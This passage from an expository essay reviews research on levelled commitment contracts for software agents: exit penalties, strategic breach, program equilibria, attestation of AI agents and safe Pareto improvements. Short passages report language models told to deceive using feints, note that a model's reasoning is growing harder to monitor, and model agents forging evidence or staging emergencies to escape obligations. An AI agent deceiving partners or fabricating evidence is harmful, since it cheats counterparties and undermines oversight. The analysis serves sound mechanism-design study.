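A trading program often signs a contract when better offers may still arrive. In the 1990s, most automated negotiation systems treated contracts between self-interested programs as binding. *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1996) proposed letting each party cancel by paying the other a penalty fixed in the contract. The paper called this a levelled-commitment contract, because a higher penalty means a stronger commitment. Cancelling ends the deal permanently, so it is a withdrawal rather than a temporary exit, and the penalty is a compensatory price.

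The alternative to a penalty was a complete contract, with terms for every combination of future events. Ten events that may or may not happen make 1,024 combinations, and a program could misreport any event that only it sees. With a penalty, each program decides for itself when leaving the contract is worth paying for.

### Waiting for the other side to cancel

Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, analyse a buyer who hires a supplier for a task at price c. Later the buyer may find a cheaper supplier, and the supplier may find a customer who pays more. Either can cancel by paying a penalty, p_b for the buyer and p_s for the supplier. When deciding whether to cancel, each sees its own outside offer but knows only the odds of the other's.

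Suppose the supplier has to announce its decision first. If it cancels, the buyer has no reason to cancel too, since it is already free and collects p_s. If the supplier stays, the buyer cancels whenever its outside price plus p_b is below c. Let q be the probability of that, and w the supplier's outside offer. The supplier expects

- w − p_s if it cancels
- q(w + p_b) + (1 − q)c if it stays.

A supplier can gain by waiting for the buyer to cancel, because it then receives the penalty and can still take its outside offer. Suppose the contract pays 10, the outside offer is 18 and each side's penalty for cancelling is 5. Cancelling gives the supplier 18 − 5 = 13. If the buyer cancels half the time, staying gives 0.5 × 23 + 0.5 × 10 = 16.5, so the supplier waits. If the buyer cancels one time in five, staying gives only 12.6, so the supplier cancels. The two choices are equally good when the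 buyer's probability of cancelling is about 23 percent.

In general the supplier cancels only if

w > c + (p_s + q × p_b) / (1 − q).

If the agent had no chance of being released, it would cancel for any offer above 15. When that chance, q, is 0.2, it cancels only for offers above 17.5, and when q is 0.5, only for offers above 25. Some contracts therefore survive even though both parties would be better off if one of them cancelled.

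This reluctance arises because one party's cancellation frees both. The parties in the worked example have no such reason to wait, because each owes its own service and still owes it if the other suspends.

### Deals that a binding contract cannot make

Freedom to cancel does not obviously help both sides. New information can never hurt a single decision-maker, but it can hurt players in a game. Sandholm and Lesser give the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which two players who both defect get 2 in total. If the buttons for choosing a move had no labels, the players would have to press at random and would get 4.5 in total on average.

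They nevertheless prove that levelled commitment can allow a deal when no binding contract would be acceptable to both sides. In their example, the buyer's outside price is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and the supplier's outside offer anywhere between 0 and 110. The buyer will not sign a binding contract above 50, its average outside price, and the supplier will not sign one below 55, its average outside offer. With a price of 52.5, a buyer's penalty of 30 and a supplier's penalty of 20, both gain on average. The supplier, who must announce its decision first, cancels if it receives an offer above 87. Otherwise, the buyer cancels if it finds a price below 22.5.

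| Arrangement | Buyer expects to pay | Supplier expects to receive | Joint gain over no contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| Binding contract at 52.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 | −5 |
| Price 52.5, penalties 30 and 20 | 45.8 | 61.7 | 10.9 |
| Price 52.5, penalties 19.2 and 3.1 | 46.9 | 65.4 | 13.5 |
| Contract kept only when that is best for the two together | | | 15.2 |

The last two rows come from applying the formulas to the same figures. The fourth row uses the best possible penalties and achieves 89 percent of the ideal.

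Levelled commitment can also improve on a binding contract that both sides would sign. Suppose the price is 45, the supplier's outside offers average 40, and the buyer's outside price again lies anywhere between 0 and 100. A levelled contract could raise the price to 46 and let only the buyer cancel, for a penalty of 6. The supplier expects 46 either way, because if the buyer cancels, it gets the penalty plus an average of 40 elsewhere. The buyer cancels when it finds a price below 40, and its expected cost falls from 45 to 38. Sandholm and Lesser use this construction to prove that for any binding contract, some levelled contract is better for both parties, provided that outside offers are bounded and either the buyer's outside price might be below the supplier's average outside offer or the supplier's offer might be above the buyer's average price. The penalty in the proof equals the supplier's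 average loss, so it is what lawyers call expectation damages, fixed in advance.

The benefit can disappear if the supplier has to turn down a guaranteed offer in order to sign. Sandholm and Lesser show that, in this case, no levelled contract does better than a binding one if the supplier has too little to fall back on when the buyer cancels.

### Choosing the penalties

Each party's decision depends on how likely the other is to cancel, so whoever sets the penalties must work out how both will respond to them. *Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm, Sikka and Norden, 1999) gives algorithms that find these responses for a given contract, and others that choose the price and penalties. It also extends the method to contracts with more than two parties.

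The first step can be done by hand in a simple case. In this case the price is still 52.5, the two sides announce at the same moment, both pay if both cancel, and the penalties are 26.25 for the buyer and 30 for the supplier. The supplier's cutoff is now c + p_s/(1 − q), where q is the probability that the buyer cancels. If the supplier thought the buyer would never cancel, it would cancel at offers above 82.5, which come a quarter of the time. A buyer who expects that will cancel only at offers below 17.5. The supplier then raises its cutoff to 88.9, the buyer responds in turn, and the cutoffs settle at about 20.5 for the buyer and 90.2 for the supplier.

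The second step is to find the penalties that produce the best cutoffs. In the example, the joint payoff is highest if the supplier cancels above 66.7 and the buyer below 33.3. At 66.7 the supplier's gain from cancelling equals the buyer's average loss, because a buyer that would have kept the contract faces an outside price between 33.3 and 100. The same holds at 33.3 with the roles reversed. A supplier that ignored the buyer's next move would need a penalty of 14.2 to cancel at 66.7. A supplier that takes that move into account is already reluctant to announce first and needs a penalty of only 3.1, so negotiators who overlook the incentive to wait will set the penalty too high.

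The rules for announcing a cancellation change the right penalties but not the total gain. Sandholm and Zhou (1999), in *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts*, prove that every version of the procedure gives the same joint payoff once the price and penalties suit it. With a contract price of 50, the example works out as follows:

| Procedure | Buyer's penalty | Supplier's penalty | Buyer's gain | Supplier's gain | Average number of penalties paid |
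|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier announces first | 16.7 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 0.60 |
| Both announce at once, and both pay if both cancel | 10.1 | 11.1 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 0.73 |
| Both announce at once, and neither pays if both cancel | 8.6 | 12.3 | 8.2 | 5.2 | 0.46 |

The parties can divide the gain of 13.5 as they like by changing the price and adjusting the penalties to match. When the supplier announces first, raising the price by 1 moves 1 from the buyer to the supplier, and a price of 48.8 splits the gain equally. If the parties fix the penalties before bargaining over the price, the total gain can shrink. The equivalence also fails if the parties dislike risk.

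Since the total is the same, Sandholm and Lesser compare the procedures on other grounds. The third procedure needs the fewest payments. Announcing in turn is easier for the parties because the second party has no reason to speculate. It also always has a single equilibrium, whereas simultaneous announcements may have several.

They also claim that, for a given chance of being released, a party is most reluctant to cancel when it must go first and least reluctant under the third procedure. Their formulas support the first claim, but the second holds only if the party's own penalty is at least as large as the other's. In their numerical example, the buyer has the smaller penalty and is more reluctant under the third procedure, where it cancels below 19.0, than under the second, where it cancels below 20.5.

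Anderson and Sandholm (1998), in *Leveled commitment contracting among myopic individually rational agents*, tested the idea in simulations with agents that accept whatever looks immediately profitable, without planning ahead. They report that the efficiency of levelled contracts depends heavily on how the penalties are set. This is compatible with the equal totals above, because Sandholm and Zhou proved those only for the best price and penalties under each procedure.

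### When a program misjudges the odds

All these calculations assume that both sides know the true odds. Sandholm and Lesser consider what happens when one side is wrong. Suppose a supplier turns down a guaranteed offer of 55 to sign a contract at 60, which the buyer can cancel by paying a penalty of 10. If the buyer cancels, the supplier gets only the penalty. The buyer's outside price lies between 0 and 100, but the supplier believes it lies between 50 and 150 and so expects the buyer never to cancel. In fact the buyer cancels half the time. The supplier receives 35 on average, 20 less than the offer it refused, while the buyer's expected cost falls from 50 to 47.5.

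When only one side's future is uncertain, as here, a mistake hurts only the party that makes it. A well-informed program can therefore evaluate a contract without estimating the other party's beliefs. If both sides may receive outside offers, one party's mistake can also harm the other. A supplier that wrongly expects the buyer to cancel will wait too long to cancel, and the buyer then does not receive the penalties it expected.

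A penalty that depends on the actual harm would protect the injured party from such surprises but shift the risk to the party that leaves. In the American auctions of radio spectrum, a bidder could retract a bid, but if the item then sold for less in a new auction, the bidder had to pay the difference. This protected the seller, but a bidder could not know beforehand how much withdrawing would cost. Sandholm and Lesser count this as a drawback compared with a fixed penalty.

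### Preventing abuse

When two programs tell each other by message whether they are backing out of a contract, each wants to go last, because if the other backs out first, the one that waited can stay in and collect the penalty. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that each program send its decision encrypted and release the key only after receiving the other's encrypted message. Neither can then read the other's decision before sending its own, or change its own afterward.

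Cheap cancellation can also trap programs in a loop. One program cancels a contract to take a better one, which leads another to cancel, and so on until somebody signs the first contract again. Penalties that rise over time can stop this by making each round more expensive, but Anderson and Sandholm found that the time must be measured from the same starting point across the whole market. If each penalty starts from zero when its contract is signed, a new contract is always cheap to cancel and the loop can continue indefinitely. *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* (2000) extended the work to agents that look ahead.

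Collecting the penalty is a more basic difficulty. Sandholm points out in *eMediator* that a shopping program can disappear by ending its own process, and that nobody can sue unless they know whom it represents. In the late 1990s, escrow companies solved part of the problem by holding the buyer's payment until the goods arrived, for a fee of about 5 percent of the price. *eMediator* describes a prototype server for electronic commerce with a tool that instead split an exchange into small instalments.

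Suppose a program buys ten units that are worth 3 each to it and pays 2 after each delivery. With no reputation to protect, it would not pay for the last unit. The seller would therefore not deliver that unit, which would leave the program no reason to pay for the ninth, and so on back to the first, as in an agreement with a known final period. If the program would lose a reputation worth at least 2 by disappearing, it pays for every unit. With units half the size, a reputation worth 1 is enough. Users of the tool therefore enter how much each side would give up to protect its reputation. A levelled contract between anonymous programs has the same weakness, because a program will pay a penalty of 20 only if it would lose at least that much by disappearing.

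Sandholm and Lesser report that Mitsubishi used levelled commitment in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan, and that others applied it to negotiation in manufacturing and in a digital library. They give no figures on how often the programs in these systems cancelled or whether the penalties were well chosen.

### Agents that learn under contract

Sandholm and Lesser's agents calculate their best strategy from known odds. Later researchers studied agents that start with no strategy and learn by trial and error which actions bring them reward, a method called reinforcement learning. When several such agents learn side by side, each pursuing its own reward, they often end up like the two parties in the worked example without an agreement, who both suspend.

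In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let software agents sign formal contracts, which are binding promises to transfer reward when specified things happen. They prove that if the range of possible contracts is wide enough and every agent can see the full state of the game, then every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one where each agent's strategy remains its best choice at every point in the game) is socially optimal. The reasoning resembles that for side payments between governments. An agent that can propose any contract does best to propose the one with the largest total gain and use the transfers to keep part of it.

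In the worked example, such a contract could charge the compensatory price of 6, which yields the full 1.9. The contract stays in force after each suspension, so it is closer to an escape clause than Sandholm and Lesser's penalties are. The proof does not cover the example, though, because the partner never sees θ.

A good equilibrium also helps little if the agents never learn to play it. Christoffersen and colleagues found practical difficulties when they trained agents with contracts in several social dilemmas, and they developed a training method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, that produced high total reward. The simulation carried out the transfers automatically, so the agents could not sign a contract and then refuse to pay.

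## Do AI agents that can verify one another need a price on exit?

An exit price makes up for the partner's lack of evidence that an emergency is real. If software agents could show each other that evidence, their contract could name the emergency and allow suspension only then. In the worked example, this would give the full joint gain of 1.9 per period without anyone having to pay or burn anything.

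Paying the partner 6 achieves as much as proof does and requires no evidence, so proof matters most to agents that cannot pay each other or have no money to spare in an emergency. Reliable proof is worth up to 0.5 per period to them because it saves them from burning 5.

### Programs that read each other

Agents first need a reason to believe each other's promises. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined two players who each submit a computer program to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each program can read the other before choosing. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. A player who submits anything else faces defection, so neither gains by changing, and both cooperate. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. He showed that in any game, programs of this kind can support every outcome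 in which each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it.

In the worked example, each agent could submit a program that suspends only in emergencies if the other program is identical, and always suspends otherwise. An agent with a temptation of 5 that submitted a different program would gain 5 but lose a service worth 5.4 on average. The agreement therefore holds even if the agents meet only once. Without such programs, they would need a discount factor of about 0.61 to sustain it, even if both could see the emergency.

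Promises that depend on other promises can be impossible to keep together. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The paper solves this by making each commitment respond to the text of the other commitment, not to the action that results from it. It also lets the two sides toss a coin that neither can rig, which Tennenholtz's programs could not do. This matters when every efficient outcome favours one side or the other. If one side must get all 10 and the other nothing, a coin toss gives each 5 on average.

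A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile, because it rejects a program that follows the same rule but names a variable differently. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise does what the other program would do when facing it. It works much like tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. With ε at 5 percent, two such programs simulate each other for about twenty steps on average before one cooperates unconditionally, and each earlier program in the chain then cooperates too. Against this program, one that always suspends gets the service only 5 percent of the time.

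In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld showed that this program also cooperates with another type, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Agents from different developers could therefore cooperate without sharing code. Cooperation is harder in larger groups. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that with three players, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the calculation may never end. With ε at 5 percent, about 600 simulations would be running ten levels down.

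### Proving an emergency

Two agents can run identical programs while one feeds its program a false θ. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, showed that agents who can make conditional commitments but cannot prove their private information are limited to outcomes in which nobody gains by lying. In the worked example, such agents would again need a price on exit.

The ability to prove a fact can be enough to make agents disclose it. Suppose that an agent's need for relief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and that its partner grants agents that offer no proof the average relief they need. At first that average is 5, so every agent that needs more than 5 proves it. The average among the rest is then 2.5, so those that need more than 2.5 prove it too, and so on until only agents with no need offer no proof. Economists call this unravelling, and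 it goes back to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. In the worked example it takes one step, because an agent that does not prove an emergency reveals that it does not have one.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) reviews cases where unravelling fails. Proof may be costly, or an agent's partner may not know whether the agent was able to provide it. An agent may also stay silent because proof would reveal something else. In the paper's example, adapted from research on war, one country demands territory from another without knowing how strong its army is. The second country could avoid a war by letting inspectors in, but the inspections would reveal a weak point that the first country could attack. So a strong country keeps the inspectors out, and the two may fight.

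Evidence can hurt an agent even when it reveals only θ. If an agent proves that its temptation is 28, a partner that can still change the terms may demand almost 28 for its consent. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that when the receiver would use what it learned to take the sender's entire gain, the sender can end up worse off than if it had no way to prove anything. The agents therefore have to fix the terms of exit before either discloses its θ.

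DiGiovanni and Clifton propose programs that reveal an agent's private information only to a program that will reveal its own and then act as agreed. The country with the weak point would admit inspectors only if the other side had already bound itself not to attack. The programs let agents reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them at least what it could expect under punishment, even if some would have gained by lying. They extend Oesterheld's idea and can be exploited slightly, because they cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε. If ε is 1 percent, a cheat gains at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

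An agent that shares its source code to gain trust may also reveal private information, including its θ. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that the agents put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's code and report only what the programs agree to disclose. They describe their framework as an ideal that no current AI system or human institution meets.

Cryptography offers a narrower solution. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a scheme in which a party irrevocably commits to a secret and later proves statements about it without revealing it. An agent could prove that its recorded θ is above 20 and reveal nothing more, but this would not prove that the recorded figure was accurate.

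### What an agent can verify about another

Existing tools for verifying software do not establish the value of θ. *AI Identity* (2026) describes remote attestation, in which a protected part of a computer's hardware produces cryptographic proof that an agent is running specific, unmodified code. Another method proves that a particular model produced a particular output. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a system whose report also covers the policy the agent was given and the inputs it received. The partner can then check that the agent received a message reporting a broken server, but not that the server broke.

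These tools have gaps even in what they cover. According to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), an agent that passes a hardware check can still silently acquire new tools. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks an agent's model, tools and instructions just before it runs, but does not check agents that the request reaches later, and was tested only in simulation. Many agents also rely on a language model that runs on another company's servers. *VET Your Agent* (2025) compares three families of proof and finds none sufficient for these agents. Hardware attestation, for instance, would require the company to change how it serves the model.

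An exit price requires less verification. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes a system that combines attestation with a shared ledger of agents' actions. Such a ledger could show that an agent suspended its service and paid, which is all the institution in Rosendorff and Milner's model has to confirm.

Reading the other agent's program is also harder than the theory assumes. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and the models did worse on programs that act partly at random. Newer models probably read code better, but they may also write more misleading code.

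Suppose each agent in the worked example misreads the other's program 12 percent of the time, and suspends its service whenever it thinks the other is a cheat. The joint gain falls from 1.9 to about 1.52, because agents sometimes punish honest partners. An agent that always suspends still gets only −0.6, so cheating is not worthwhile and the agreement survives. Cheating would become worthwhile only if the agents misread each other more than about 37 percent of the time.

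Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs that played against each other and could read each other's code. Models told to deceive where it helped tried to exploit opponents more often than the others and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not do much better than their opponents. A neural network's commitments, by contrast, may be encoded in millions of numerical weights, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that revealing a model's source code may be impractical. A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is easier to read, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

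An agent could instead let a short, readable program act for it. The agent would then have to use attestation to show that this program controls the agent's actions.

### Emergencies that nobody listed, and evidence that someone chose

A contract can list only the emergencies its drafters foresaw. Suppose the list in the worked example covers four emergencies in five. An agent whose code binds it to the list must still provide the service in the remaining fifth of emergencies, even though suspending would gain it 25 on average, and the joint gain falls to 1.52. As with emergencies that a party cannot prove, the remedy is a second exit, which an agent can use without giving a reason if it burns 5. This raises the joint gain to 1.8.

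The agents could ask a language model to judge whether a new situation counts as an emergency, but the model would sometimes be wrong. Inflexible commitments are also open to exploitation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that the ability to make commitments can both cause and reduce risks, and that others can adapt their behaviour to an agent committed to cooperating whatever happens. It cites the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose offer of unlimited shrimp has been partly blamed for its bankruptcy.

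Selectively reported evidence can mislead even when it is true. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run others and report only the results it likes. They find that this ability can hurt the sender, because a receiver who is unsure how many experiments the sender ran does not fully trust the results.

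An agent with many sensors and logs has the same opportunity. Suppose ten indicators each detect every real emergency but also give a false alarm in 5 percent of ordinary periods, independently of the others. If any one indicator counts as proof, an agent can find a false alarm in about 40 percent of ordinary periods, and the joint gain falls to about 0.64. If the contract names a single indicator in advance, the gain is about 1.74.

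### Staged emergencies

An agent may also be able to create the evidence to justify its exit. A supplier that owes computing capacity could fill its own servers with pointless work and then truthfully claim to have no capacity left, which even perfect verification would confirm.

Suppose an agent can stage an emergency at a cost of 4 and always convince its partner. It then gains by staging one whenever its ordinary temptation exceeds 4, which happens in 18 percent of periods. Each staged emergency gives the agent 4.5 on average, costs it 4 and harms its partner by 6, so the joint gain falls from 1.9 to 0.91. A price of 1 on every exit prevents this, because staging an emergency and exiting then cost 5 in total, which equals the largest ordinary temptation. If the agents burn the price, the joint gain is 0.1 × (25 − 6 − 1) = 1.8.

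In general, if c is the cost of staging an emergency, the price has to be at least

p = 5 − c,

and no price is necessary once c reaches 5. Verification lowers the necessary price by the cost of faking. The next table shows the joint gain per obligation per period for different beliefs about that cost.

| Rule for suspending | Faking is impossible | Faking costs 4 | Faking costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
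| Prove an emergency | 1.9 | 0.91 | −0.53 |
| Prove an emergency and burn 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Prove an emergency and burn 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Burn 5, no proof | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Pay the partner 6, no proof | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Agents that wrongly trust their evidence lose far more than agents that set an unnecessary price on exit. If they cannot pay each other and are unsure whether faking costs 2 or 4, they should have to burn 3 to exit. If they can pay each other, an exit price of 6 protects them no matter how much faking costs.

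Software may make faking cheaper over time. If an agent spends 4 once on a forged data feed that it can reuse without limit, a price of 1 no longer deters it when δ is 0.9, because it expects to use the forgery many times. The price has to rise to about 3.3, which leaves a joint gain of about 1.57 if the agents burn the payment. If many agents share the cost of the forgery, the price has to rise towards 5, the price needed without verification.

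The calculation assumes that only fakers bear the cost of faking. If honest agents bear it too, it is simply another burned price.

### Copies that exit together

Many agents may be copies of one model. If copies judge situations alike, they may decide to suspend at the same moment. This is an inference from weak evidence. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports on a game of matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The first player's best strategy is to choose each option half the time. With reasoning switched on, two of the models, Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B, chose the same option in more than 99 percent of runs. But the models answered much the same question in every run, whereas copies working for different clients see different information.

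If the inference is right, verification would not help, because every copy's emergency might be real. Suppose an agent buys services from ten others. If their emergencies are independent, at least five suspend together in about one period in 600. If they all respond to the same trigger, all ten suspend in one period in ten. The harm may also be greater than 6 each, because the buyer has nobody else to turn to. If it were 30 each, it would exceed the average gain of 25 from suspending, but a price of 6 would still allow suspension. Since everyone can see how many agents suspend at once, the agents could make the price rise with that number. They would also have to watch for self-fulfilling exits, as with currencies, since buyers who expect a mass suspension may stop relying on the service early.

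### Renegotiating instead of paying

Agents that can read each other's programs may also avoid the losses from a conflict without setting a price on exit. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the rules that leave every party at least as well off however the original conflict would have turned out. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties about to fight over territory. The parties could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war. Both avoid the cost of fighting, and neither has to reveal or agree on anything else about how the war would have gone.

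DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements using programs that renegotiate. Each program has a default demand and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with better ones. The programs first work out what outcome their defaults would produce. If both rules select the same improvement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise, they keep the default outcome. In one example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. The first principal gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, the second gets the reverse, and both get 1 from slot 3. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. With renegotiation, the principals meet in slot 3 and each gets 1.

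A willingness to renegotiate need not weaken an agent's position. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents always do at least as well with some renegotiating program as without one, provided they are certain that others will not treat them worse for using it. Under similar assumptions, each agent can safely accept any improvement up to the least it would get in any efficient outcome, which is 1 in the meeting example. Renegotiation also makes commitment races less dangerous, because incompatible demands no longer have to end in deadlock.

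Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let the parties burn value, pay each other or make deals with outsiders. In their version of the game of chicken, two players who both dare get −9 each. If only one dares, it gets 5 and the other 1, and if both swerve each gets 3. The second player can also concede, which gives the first 8 and itself nothing, so it never would. The players agree to play a substitute game in which every payoff v becomes

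0.5v + 2.5.

A crash now gives each player −2 instead of −9, and no outcome is worse for either. Since all payoffs change in proportion, both have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. When only the first player dares, the second concedes and the first pays it 3, which gives them payoffs of 5 and 3. In other games the players have to burn part of the gain to keep the payoffs in proportion, whereas a burned exit price is meant to deter exit.

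Safe improvements remove less of the need for a price when one agent wants to suspend its service. Suppose the default in the worked example is the rigid promise. Suspension makes the partner lose 6, so it is safe for the partner only with a payment of at least 6. Renegotiation then becomes a paid exit, at a price between 6 and θ. The agents' rules must also set the same price, or the service continues and wastes 19 on average. Under a free escape clause, the partner accepts a loss in that period in return for the same right later. This is a good bargain on average, but it is not a safe improvement, because the partner is worse off in some outcomes.

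A lottery can replace a war because its odds are fixed in advance. For the same reason, it cannot replace a check, which is useful only if its result depends on whether the emergency is real.

Agents might avoid the waste of a burned price by making a deal with an outsider. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that selling an outside party a contract whose value depends on how the game turns out makes an improvement possible in almost any game where the players' interests are not completely opposed. In the worked example, the agents could sell an outsider the right to collect 5 whenever one of them suspends. This right is worth 0.5 per obligation per period, so a fair payment for it would bring the joint gain back to 1.9. Each agent would still lose 5 by suspending, and its partner would have no reason to provoke a suspension. But the outsider would have a reason to provoke one, and would also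 have to know how often emergencies occur.
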